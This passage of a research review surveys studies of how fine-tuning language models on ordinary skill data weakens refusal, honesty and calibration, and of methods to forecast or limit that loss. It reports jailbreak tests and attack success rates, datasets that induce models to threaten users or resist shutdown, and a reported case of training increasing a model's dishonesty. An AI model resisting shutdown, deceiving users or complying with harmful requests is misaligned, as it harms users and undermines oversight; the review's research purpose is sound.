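It is puzzling that unrelated training weakens refusal only if the directions behind refusal are distinct from those a new skill uses. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether they are in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), using five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the largest singular directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned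 the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the subspace.

The retained part improved mathematics more than an equally large part from random directions did, and after harmful training it also increased harmfulness more. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general and aren't specific to safety. In another test, they trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then removed the part of the weight change inside the candidate subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy.

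They also compared the main directions of different weight changes. If Q₁ and Q₂ each contain k perpendicular unit vectors in an m-dimensional space, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / k.

The overlap measure equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/m for random ones. Every pair of changes overlapped more than chance would predict. In the aligned models, the greatest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful changes, not between the harmful changes and alignment.

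If different kinds of training share directions this way, a mathematics update can reach the weights behind refusal without curvature. The result doesn't refute Springer and colleagues, though, because they define the sensitive subspace by Fisher values rather than by the weight changes from alignment. A direction can be highly sensitive for both refusal and mathematics.

Some of the published figures suggest that the alignment directions contributed more to the harm than to the skill. After the mixed training, keeping the quarter of directions most important to alignment gave Qwen2.5-7B a harmfulness score of 1.56, compared with 1.40 for random directions and 1.30 before training. Accuracy was 75% with either the alignment or the random directions. The differences are small, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't show this pattern.

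Ponkshe and colleagues also found no separate subspace for harmful prompts in the models' activations. This is consistent with the accurate harmfulness probes described earlier, because two groups of points can span the same dimensions and still lie on opposite sides of a plane.

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) checked whether methods for locating safety weights find the same components when the harmful prompts change. They applied each method to ten sets of harmful prompts, then divided the number of components found every time by the number found at least once. Most of these ratios fell between 0.28 and 0.72. For a neuron-level method in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.16 after they excluded neurons that also mattered for harmless requests. They could not reproduce a fourth method, which looks for whole safety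 layers.

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region, but their measure of overlap is very strict. Suppose each of the ten sets contains 100 neurons, of which 90 are common to all ten sets and the other ten appear in no other set. The sets then contain 190 different neurons in total, and the measure is 90/190, or 0.47. Even a value of 0.16 is compatible with about two thirds of the neurons in each set being common to all ten. The low figures are better evidence that safety and general ability share neurons than that safety has no stable core.

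*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compares weights with activations more directly. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for several domains with and without safety data, then calculated the difference in weights between each safe adapter and its unsafe counterpart. Between domains, these differences had a cosine similarity of only 0.028, but their effects on activations were similar and close to one-dimensional. Many different weight changes can therefore strengthen the same refusal signal. This would explain how researchers can find a single refusal direction in the residual stream but no matching direction in the weights.

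Other work disputes the extent of this entanglement. *LSSF* presents a method for restoring refusal after fine-tuning that relies on a low-rank safety subspace, which it reports is stable during training and isolated from general abilities. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. It proves that, in an idealised model of superposition, researchers can locate a safety subspace as precisely as they like from sparse autoencoder features, but some error always remains if they use the original activations.

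*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) proposes changing the weight coordinates to separate safety from general learning, since the two overlap in the usual coordinates. Finding such coordinates wouldn't protect refusal by itself, because ordinary fine-tuning would still update the weights in the usual coordinates.

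## Forecasting the loss from the training data

A forecast that training will weaken refusal, honesty or calibration is most useful before training starts, when developers can still change the data or the model. The Overlap Score and the Reciprocal Activation Shift cannot be used that early, because both require a model that has already changed. Before training, a person or a language model can read the data for signs that it will weaken these behaviors, or developers can examine the activations and gradients that the data produces in the model. A short trial run adds evidence, but since it involves training, it can only forecast the effects of a longer run.

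### Reading the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts based mainly on reading the training data. Its more than 5,000 questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception. Each asks how likely it is that training a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common.

Ten of the datasets contain a deliberate flaw, such as finance answers that hide uncertainty. Six contain verified questions and answers in fields such as astronomy and law. The other 16 are samples from two public instruction collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and ten of these samples have flawed examples mixed in. To measure each failure mode, the researchers gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, and sampled 20 responses to every question.

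The forecaster combines four signals. The base rate, α, is how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs. The model's starting point, b, is how often it chose the misaligned answers before training. For the other two signals, GPT-5 searches the dataset and writes a short report on any harmful patterns, and a second language model uses the report to score how coherently the data push towards each failure mode. The score for the failure in question is γ, and the highest score for any failure is B.

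A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b.

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% if B and γ are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71% if α is as well. B and γ have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't separate their effects, and the negative weight on γ isn't evidence that data aimed at a failure make it less likely. Leaving γ out made the forecasts no worse.

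The researchers fitted the regression to results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets excluded from the fitting. Its AUC was 0.801. Frontier models prompted with the same question scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast the effects of their own training scored 0.448.

The Brier score measures the error in the probabilities themselves, and lower is better. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22.3%. Forecasting 22.3% for every case would give a Brier score of 0.223 × 0.777, or 0.173. The forecaster scored 0.134, about 23% lower. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals in its prompt, ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the constant forecast's.

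About two thirds of the gain over the constant forecast required no reading of the training data. A version with only α, the base rate of each failure, and b, the model's behavior before training, had a Brier score of 0.148. But the base rate is the same for every dataset, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them. Among cases with the same failure mode, α alone had an AUC of 0.50, while the full forecaster reached 0.79.

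The forecaster is much worse at distinguishing between models, because b is the only signal that depends on the model. Chen, Lee and colleagues attribute up to 40% of the variation in outcomes to particular combinations of model and dataset, although that figure includes measurement noise. In tests by Springer and colleagues, training on the same 100 GSM8K examples made Qwen much more harmful but Llama hardly more so. The forecaster would give both models nearly the same forecast unless their starting rates differed greatly.

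### Harmless training as the zero point

The 16 failure modes include harmful compliance, hallucination and concealing uncertainty, which roughly correspond to lost refusal, honesty and calibration. The questions on concealing uncertainty test whether a model prefers an answer that hides doubt. They don't compare its confidence with its accuracy, so a model could pass them and still be badly calibrated. For some models, providers' content filters blocked the questions on harmful compliance. The headline figures pool all the failure modes, and forecasting accuracy could be quite different for harmful compliance alone.

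A larger obstacle is the definition of a failure. Chen, Lee and colleagues count an increase only if it is statistically significant and larger than

τ = μ + Kσ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change in the same model after training on each of the six verified question-and-answer sets. K was chosen for each model so that, on average, no more than 5% of results from such harmless data would pass.

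If these six datasets raise a model's harmful compliance by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and K is 2, the threshold is 6 points. A mathematics dataset that raises harmful compliance by 5 points would then count as causing no failure, even though it weakens refusal.

The rule suits its purpose of separating the effect of flawed content from the drift that any fine-tuning causes. But training on verified answers about astronomy or law is also narrow capability training, and the rule subtracts its usual effect. Most of the positive cases therefore come from flawed data, so an AUC of 0.801 is weak evidence that anyone can forecast losses from harmless data. The benchmark's own harmless runs would provide a better test. Researchers could check whether anything they knew before training predicts μ, the average change after harmless training for each model and failure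 mode.

All the training was supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples per dataset, so the results may not apply to larger datasets or to reinforcement learning, where the reward can matter as much as the data.

### Projecting the data onto a trait

Training data that looks harmless to a reader can still produce unusual activations in the model. Researchers can use these activations to forecast changes in the model's character traits with persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. They find the vector for a trait much as they find a refusal direction, by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't.

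To forecast the effect of a dataset, researchers compare each training answer yᵢ to prompt xᵢ with the answer yᵢ′ that the untrained model would give. If h is the model's average activation over an answer and v is the persona vector scaled to length 1, the expected push towards the trait is

(1/n) Σ (h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ′)) · v.

The comparison with the model's own answers matters because all answers to mathematics problems may have a high projection, including those the model already gives. When the model is trained on its own answers, the sum is zero, which is consistent with Fraser and colleagues' finding that such training did much less harm.

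The forecast assumes that v still represents the trait after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption for post-training, since it found that persona directions formed early in pretraining could still steer the model afterward. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure can't extract some directions, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes works instead. A failed extraction therefore means that the forecast is missing, which is not evidence that the trait is safe. The paper also leaves open whether the overall pattern of traits survives fine-tuning.

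### Simulating training without changing the weights

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, skip the choice of a trait and try to simulate the effect of the whole dataset. They run every training example through the untrained model and average the activations at the last token, separately for each layer. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

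a′ = a + k × (average activation on the training data).

The changed answers are the forecast. The method took 450 to 710 seconds on one GPU, compared with 1,700 to 7,400 seconds for LoRA training.

The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B in per cent. In the first four rows, the training data looked unrelated to the preference it was designed to induce. The last four rows show the share of unsafe answers to attack prompts.

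| Training data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Preference for New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
| Preference for Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| Preference for the UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Harmless instructions, no safety topics | 40.75 | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Harmless instructions on safety topics | 40.75 | 47.25 | 41.85 |
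| Secure code | 40.75 | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 40.75 | 44.85 | 45.40 |

The method forecast the direction of change correctly in seven of the eight rows. For New York City, it forecast a small rise, but the preference almost vanished. It also missed most of the shift towards Reagan.

For unsafe answers, the forecasts were wrong by 4.0 points on average. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by 4.2 points, so the method predicted little beyond the direction of change, which was upwards in every case. It also ranked both sets of harmless instructions as riskier than both sets of code, but both sets of code raised unsafe answers more. Training on secure code raised them by 7.1 points, more than training on insecure code did, even though writing secure code is an ordinary skill with no evident flaw.

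The choice of k weakens even these results. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as the forecast, without defining "best". If it means the result closest to the true outcome, the forecast depended on knowing that outcome. If it means the highest rate, the method could never forecast a fall, because k = 0 gives the original model's rate, and this would explain the miss on New York City. The forecast also varies widely with k. For Reagan, it rose to about 20% at k = 2 and dropped at k = 3, because high values tend to turn the model's text into nonsense. A fair test would choose k using some datasets and use that value to forecast the results of others.

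### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Preference data contain more information for a forecast, because each example shows what the training rewards and what it discourages. In theory, the best model under such training gives an answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β controls how far the model may move. If a feature such as a warning adds 1 to the reward and β is 0.5, answers with a warning become e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to otherwise equal answers without one. Features that separate preferred from rejected answers should therefore change most.

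Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Dolci's preference data in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They used a sparse autoencoder to list each answer's features and grouped features that tend to occur together. They also grouped the answer pairs by content. Within each group of pairs, they measured how much more often a feature appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones, then subtracted the same difference for the rest of the data. This removes effects found throughout the dataset, such as preferred answers being longer.

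They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and compared its answers before and after. The forecast accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which forecast changes for particular kinds of prompt, had a lower R² of 0.58, partly because some of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The analysis also identified examples that reward compliance with unsafe requests, which suggested that refusal would weaken. The trained model did become less safe on standard tests, as did other models with up to 70 billion parameters. This is the clearest case of a correct forecast of weaker refusal, but the training data visibly taught compliance. The R² values also cover only prompts from the training collection, so they don't show how well the method forecasts behaviour on other subjects.

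This method would get much less information from a set of mathematics problems. Such a set usually has no rejected answers, although the model's own answers could take their place, as in persona projection. More importantly, neither set of answers would contain refusals, and the problems would contain no harmful requests. The method would therefore tend to forecast no change in refusal, which would be wrong for the models in which Yan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found a loss. If refusal weakens because of overlapping directions or weights, the cause is how the model stores the skill, which can't be found by listing what the data reward.

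### Scoring individual examples

Other methods score each example by how much it is likely to weaken refusal. Representation scores measure whether the example's activations are closer to those on harmful answers or to those on refusals. Gradient scores estimate whether one training step on the example would move the weights towards those of a less safe model. Both can flag examples that contain nothing harmful.

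A representation score takes little compute because it needs no gradients. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored all of Alpaca in half an hour on one graphics processor. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attack success rate on HarmBench was 3.5% before training, 18.5% after training on 1,000 random examples, and 39.0% after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples. *DataShield* measures how far each example shifts activations along a direction from refusal to compliance, and reports that its score outperforms the Layer-Aware score and several others.

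Studies that propose a score tend to find it the best, so tests of that score in competing studies are informative. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* proposes a gradient score and compares it with earlier ones. For each score, the study sorted the examples by risk, took five groups of 1,000, ranging from the highest scores to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each. If a score is good, attack success rates should fall steadily from the first group to the last.

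With the new gradient score, the rates fell steadily across the five groups in 10 of 12 tests. A random ordering would produce this pattern about once in 120 tests. With the score by Li, Li and colleagues, the rates did not fall steadily in any of six tests. That score still separated the first and last groups well on some data, such as Dolly with Qwen3-8B, where their rates were 84.2% and 1.1%. But in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the group ranked riskiest did slightly less damage than the group ranked safest.

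The gradient score can't be computed without some training. It requires two reference models, one with extra safety training and one trained on harmful answers, as well as checkpoints from a fine-tuning run. But scores from Qwen3-8B also put the groups in the right order for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so one set of reference models can be used for several target models.

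A ranking still doesn't predict how much refusal a model will lose. Fine-tuning on Dolly's riskiest group of examples led to an attack success rate of 79.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 45.3% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Predicting the loss from a score would require outcomes from many models and datasets, like those Chen, Lee and colleagues collected.

### Scores on skill data

Alpaca and Dolly mix many kinds of instruction. For narrow capability training, it matters more whether a few identifiable examples cause the loss when the data covers one skill. Li, Li and colleagues used their score to filter datasets of code, medical questions and mathematics before training. The table compares attack success rates after filtering with those for a random baseline, measured on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful requests.

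| Model and training data | Before training | Random baseline | Filtered by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, code | 11.25 | 28.00 | 22.00 |
| Llama 3 8B, medical | 11.25 | 29.25 | 28.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 11.25 | 18.75 | 18.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 13.25 | 14.50 | 10.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 13.25 | 11.00 | 10.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 13.25 | 14.50 | 14.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 9.25 | 37.50 | 31.50 |
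| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 9.25 | 25.75 | 20.50 |

Filtering lowered the rate by 4 to 6 points for code and left coding ability about the same. For mathematics, the difference was three requests in one model and none in the other. Where training had caused a large rise, most of it remained after filtering. In these data, the loss doesn't seem to come mainly from the examples that the score flags. Guo and colleagues similarly found that low-conflict examples still broke refusal.

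*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient scores on a much larger scale. It calculated gradients only in the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and compared each example with a collection of unsafe answers. Scoring all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, which covers many skills, took about an hour on eight GPUs.

They removed the fifth of the examples with the highest scores and trained three other small models on the rest. To test refusal, they took harmful requests and added strings of tokens chosen to make each model comply. Compared with training on the full collection, removing these examples lowered the attack success rate from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an OLMo model. Removing the fifth that a language model judged least safe lowered the rate by at most two percentage points. Gradients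 therefore seem to carry information that a language model misses when it reads the same data.

The study gives weaker evidence on whether one can forecast which failures will appear. The researchers also tested whether gradient similarity to misaligned answers could distinguish insecure code from matched secure code. The AUC was 0.604 in a Qwen model and 0.865 in a Mistral model, but both models had already been trained on the insecure code. The test therefore traced a known failure back to its source, and the same gradients might be less informative in a model not yet trained on that code.

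The method removed 7.9%, 19.4% and 17.2% of the examples in three mathematics sets, all below the overall 20%, so mathematics did not stand out as especially risky. In these sets, it more often removed word problems that track quantities through a story and solutions in which a program had crashed, and it tended to keep explicit algebra. GSM8K consists of such word problems, and Yan and colleagues found that training on it weakened refusal more than training on bare calculations did. The two findings agree, but Reddy and colleagues stress that their patterns are only suggestive. A direct test would train one model on word problems and another on the same calculations written as equations, with answers of equal length.

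### Side effects that readers don't foresee

Some datasets change a model's behaviour in ways that experts can't predict by reading them. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but induce one of eight behaviours, such as threatening the user or resisting shutdown. They asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which behaviour each would induce.

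The 21 researchers who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the dataset induced in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets induced several of the eight behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same datasets, but it named the behaviour that the search had aimed for in only 57% of trials. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. Someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did.

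The original model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and after fine-tuning it was more willing to engage with them. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why the side effect was so common. If so, the most predictable result of training on these varied datasets was that the model declined less often, almost regardless of the data's subject. That resembles the harmless drift that Chen, Lee and colleagues subtract from their labels.

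The search selected datasets whose effects were hard to foresee, so people may predict the effects of ordinary data better. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. Those that lasted often appeared in other models too. About 72% of the datasets, all found with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, also induced their behaviour in five other Qwen and Llama models. The share was only 53% for datasets whose effects the automated readers all missed, so the effects that were hardest to foresee also transferred less often.

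The same problem has occurred in a commercial model. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 increased dishonesty after deployment, even though the data looked like ordinary training material. Few cases of skill data weakening honesty in a frontier model have been documented, and a single case isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

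### Making a forecast

No published method has reliably forecast how much refusal, honesty or calibration a model will lose when trained on harmless skill data. A developer can still do better than guessing by starting from past results and adjusting the estimate only as far as the evidence justifies.

The forecast needs a definite question, such as whether the share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI will rise by more than five percentage points. The share rose that much in four of Yan and colleagues' eight models after GSM8K training and in two of Zhu and colleagues' seven runs, or 6 of 15 in total. This makes 40% a reasonable starting estimate for supervised fine-tuning on mathematics or reasoning data. Even if the 15 runs were independent and typical, its standard error would be about 13 percentage points.

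Reading the training data can change this estimate a lot. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, harmful answers rose by more than five points in six of eight models when the solutions contained mental shortcuts, but in only one of eight when a language model had rewritten the solutions to avoid them. Long thinking passages are another warning sign, because Zhu and colleagues' tuned models gave far more harmful answers when they wrote such passages. Answers close to what the model would write itself suggest a smaller loss. Examples that comply with unsafe requests are also worth looking for, since even collections that pass as harmless can contain them.

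An activation check deserves less weight. The most relevant one would project the training answers onto the model's refusal direction, subtract the projection of the model's own answers, and compare the difference with the same difference for a neutral dataset. No study has shown that this check distinguishes models that lose refusal after skill training from those that keep it. Until one does, a worrying result justifies running a longer trial, but not changing the forecast by more than a few points.

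Of these checks, only a small trial measures the disposition itself. It works best on the model that the developer intends to train. Results from other models also help, at least for flawed data. When Chen, Lee and colleagues showed frontier models how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset, the frontier models' AUC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first such result. But a trial on a smaller model from the same family can mislead, because harmless reasoning data weakened refusal in Zhu and colleagues' two smaller Qwen2.5 models and not in the 14-billion-parameter one.

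A trial can also stop too early to reveal the loss. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked Qwen3-8B through training on 5,000 Dolly examples. At first the weights moved quickly in an unsafe direction, but a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. Under the quartic law that Springer and colleagues propose, if the full training run would produce a 16-point rise, a trial half as long would show a rise of only one point, which is easy to mistake for noise. Testing at several checkpoints shows whether the loss is speeding up. A trial that finds no loss should lower the forecast only modestly.

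Odds make it easier to combine the evidence. An estimate of 40% is odds of 2 to 3. Suppose the trial shows a small but clear rise, and the developer judges this result to be three times as likely if the full run will pass the five-point mark as it is if the run won't. The odds become 6 to 3, or 67%. The factor of three is a judgement, because no published study has enough pairs of trial and full runs to estimate it. If the trial and the reading of the data reflect the same cause, such as long thinking passages, they shouldn't both count in full.

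The written forecast should give this probability and a range for the size of the change, and the developer should score it after the full run. If the rise exceeds five points, a forecast of 67% has a Brier score of 0.11, compared with 0.36 for staying at 40%. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.45 and 0.16. The average score over many runs shows whether the extra checks improve on the base rate.

Honesty and calibration need their own forecasts, with different base rates. The training method may predict a loss of calibration better than the data does. Standard RLVR worsened calibration outside the trained domain in all six comparisons described earlier, so a developer who plans to reward only correct answers can forecast some loss of calibration on other subjects more confidently than any loss of refusal. The size of the calibration loss is much harder to forecast because it varied widely.

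## Training the skill while keeping the dispositions

A developer who expects training to weaken refusal, honesty or calibration can change how the model learns the skill. Comparing training methods also tests whether the loss is inevitable. If one method teaches the skill and leaves the model's dispositions intact, then the losses under other methods were not a necessary result of learning the skill. Researchers need to measure both the skill and the disposition to test this, and many studies report only one.

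### Supervised and preference objectives

In *Objective Matters* (2026), Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues compared six training objectives, using the same LoRA settings and learning rate for each. They trained several models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on GSM8K, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity. To test refusal, they put the harmful requests from StrongREJECT into five jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, for example by asking the model to play an unrestricted assistant.

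Besides SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), they tested four less common objectives. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a term to the SFT loss that favours better answers over worse ones. Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token meaning "safe" or "unsafe" before each example. Inoculation prompting inserts a request for bad behaviour into half of the training prompts, so that the model ties any bad behaviour it learns to that request. KL-regularised fine-tuning penalises the model for moving away from the original model's output probabilities.

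After 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, attack success rates were similar for all six objectives, but they differed at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that SFT and DPO make a model most vulnerable, while ORPO and KL regularisation limit the damage.

The published averages only partly support this. Across all training lengths and jailbreaks, the attack success rate after GSM8K was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT, 9.1% for DPO and 11.5% for KL regularisation. If KL regularisation had matched SFT early and beaten it later, its average would be lower than SFT's, but it was three points higher. On the other three datasets, every average was between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of almost two points. The KL penalty may have been too weak, since its coefficient was 0.001. The published formula also subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward movement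 away from the original model if the code did the same.

ORPO's advantage may come from its data. It used preference pairs that contrasted safe answers with unsafe ones, so its training included safety examples that SFT's did not. DPO also used such pairs and did no better than SFT, which suggests that the objective matters too.

### Reading a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots the skill against the disposition, with one point for each training run. One run dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, inoculation prompting gave 73.5% accuracy and a 9.3% attack success rate, while ORPO gave 60.0% and 8.7%, so neither dominates the other. Inoculation prompting is still the better choice on these two measures, because its accuracy is 13.5 points higher and its attack success rate is only 0.6 points higher, which is less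 than the margin of error on the averages above.

Both runs used the same number of tokens, but they ended with different levels of skill. A fairer comparison would look for an earlier checkpoint of the inoculation run with at least 60% accuracy. If its attack success rate was below 8.7%, that checkpoint would be at least as accurate as ORPO's and more resistant to attacks. The plot should also include the original model to show how much skill each run added and how much it weakened refusal.

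A method can also protect one disposition but not another. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked the models questions designed to reveal narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Agreement with these traits rose about as much after inoculation prompting as after SFT, but did not change significantly after ORPO or KL regularisation. Inoculation prompting may have taught the models only to ignore requests to misbehave, which would help against jailbreaks but not on questions that contain no such request. This explanation assumes that the answers to the altered prompts were still correct solutions, as the description suggests.

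### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning, which *Objective Matters* did not test, with SFT on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new skill and six benchmarks of earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the earlier abilities almost unchanged. SFT reached similar levels of skill only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

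They attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's output probabilities, measured by the KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers the model already gives, so the model tends towards 80% A and 20% B. The divergence of this distribution from the original is log 2, or 0.69. SFT on worked solutions that all use method B moves the model towards 100% B, a divergence of log 10, or 2.30. Both models now solve the problem every time, but SFT has moved the model more than three times as far from the original.

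In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the perfect solution that diverges least from the original model. In their language models, divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier it accounted for 96%, while the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%. When they trained the classifier with SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. How far a model diverges therefore seems to matter more than which algorithm trains it. They did not measure refusal, though.

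Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) did measure it in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, and concluded that RLVR maintains safety while SFT weakens it. The table gives their results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and three models trained from it. A classifier judged the models' answers to 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

| Model | Harmful answers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
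| Original | 9.9 | 81.6 | 13.3 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 15.7 | 82.2 | 16.7 |
| SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5 | 93.2 | 60.0 |
| SFT (s1.1) | 50.3 | 91.6 | 53.3 |

The RLVR model refused more than the SFT models, but it had learned very little. Its gain on AIME amounts to one problem out of 30. The SFT models are public and were trained by other groups on different data with long reasoning passages, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference in refusal comes from the objective, the data or the skill gained.

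RLVR also did some harm, since the rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is almost four times its standard error. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 14.3% to 17.1% after RLVR on mathematics and to 14.9% after RLVR on code, but both rises could be due to chance. Cho and colleagues report an average fall of 3.2 points after RLVR, but their average includes versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no instruction tuning and gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts before RLVR.

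The two SFT models are more informative about whether the loss is inevitable. OpenThinker and s1.1 started from the same model, but OpenThinker was better at mathematics and gave harmful answers about half as often. Much of the refusal that s1.1 lost was therefore not required for its mathematical skill.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why RLVR should preserve safety. For each prompt, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each line of reasoning by e^(g/β), where g is its chance of success and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If success and safety are unrelated, this reweighting leaves the average safety of the answers unchanged. But the calculation treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out how training on mathematics changes weights that the model also uses for harmful prompts.

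The evidence is mixed on whether divergence predicts the loss of refusal. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on GSM8K with many settings and found that safety and helpfulness scores both fell as divergence grew, though less in larger models. But in Yan and colleagues' four models, divergence was not consistently related to harmful responses.

Reinforcement learning gives even less assurance that a model will stay honest and calibrated. Keeping the model close to the original helps little when the reward favours guessing, though rewards that also score confidence can protect calibration.

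### Learning rate, stopping point and low-rank updates

Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning change several things at once. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated one of them, whether a model learns from its own text (on-policy) or someone else's (off-policy). They distilled a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the teacher) into one with 1 billion (the student), using text written by either the student or the teacher.

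Forgetting depended heavily on the learning rate and little on the source of the text. At a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. With forward KL, a loss that penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher gives high probability, accuracy on the trained tasks was 71% to 73% at both rates, so the higher rate added almost no skill.

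This counts against the idea that training a model on its own text is enough to protect it. Distance may still matter, because both kinds of text pulled the student towards the same teacher and may have moved it equally far. A stricter test would measure the student's divergence on the trained task at each learning rate. If the divergence was the same at both rates, it could not explain why forgetting differed so much.

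*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) provides a small counterexample to the idea that how far a model's outputs move determines how much of its earlier performance it loses. On a different measure of that distance, two models had moved almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092), but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

Lowering the learning rate is easy to try, and it fits Kim and colleagues' finding that better settings prevented much of the loss of refusal. But a rate that protects earlier abilities under one objective could leave a model undertrained under another. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments with reverse KL, a loss that concentrates on tokens to which the student already assigns high probability, accuracy ranged from 35% to 72% and depended heavily on the learning rate.

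Stopping training early limits the damage if the skill stops improving before the disposition weakens. In *Objective Matters*, the training objectives differed little in vulnerability up to 50,000 tokens, and changes in personality traits became clear only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. A developer can save checkpoints, plot skill and refusal for each, and keep the last checkpoint before refusal starts to fall. This doesn't work when the disposition weakens first, as in the collapse that Guo and colleagues found within 25 updates.

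LoRA at least delayed that collapse, but this is weak evidence that low-rank updates protect refusal at a given level of skill, because the training taught no particular skill. LoRA may also have protected the model early on only because it changed the model less. A fair comparison would require tuning the learning rate separately for LoRA and full updates, then measuring refusal at equal accuracy on the new task.

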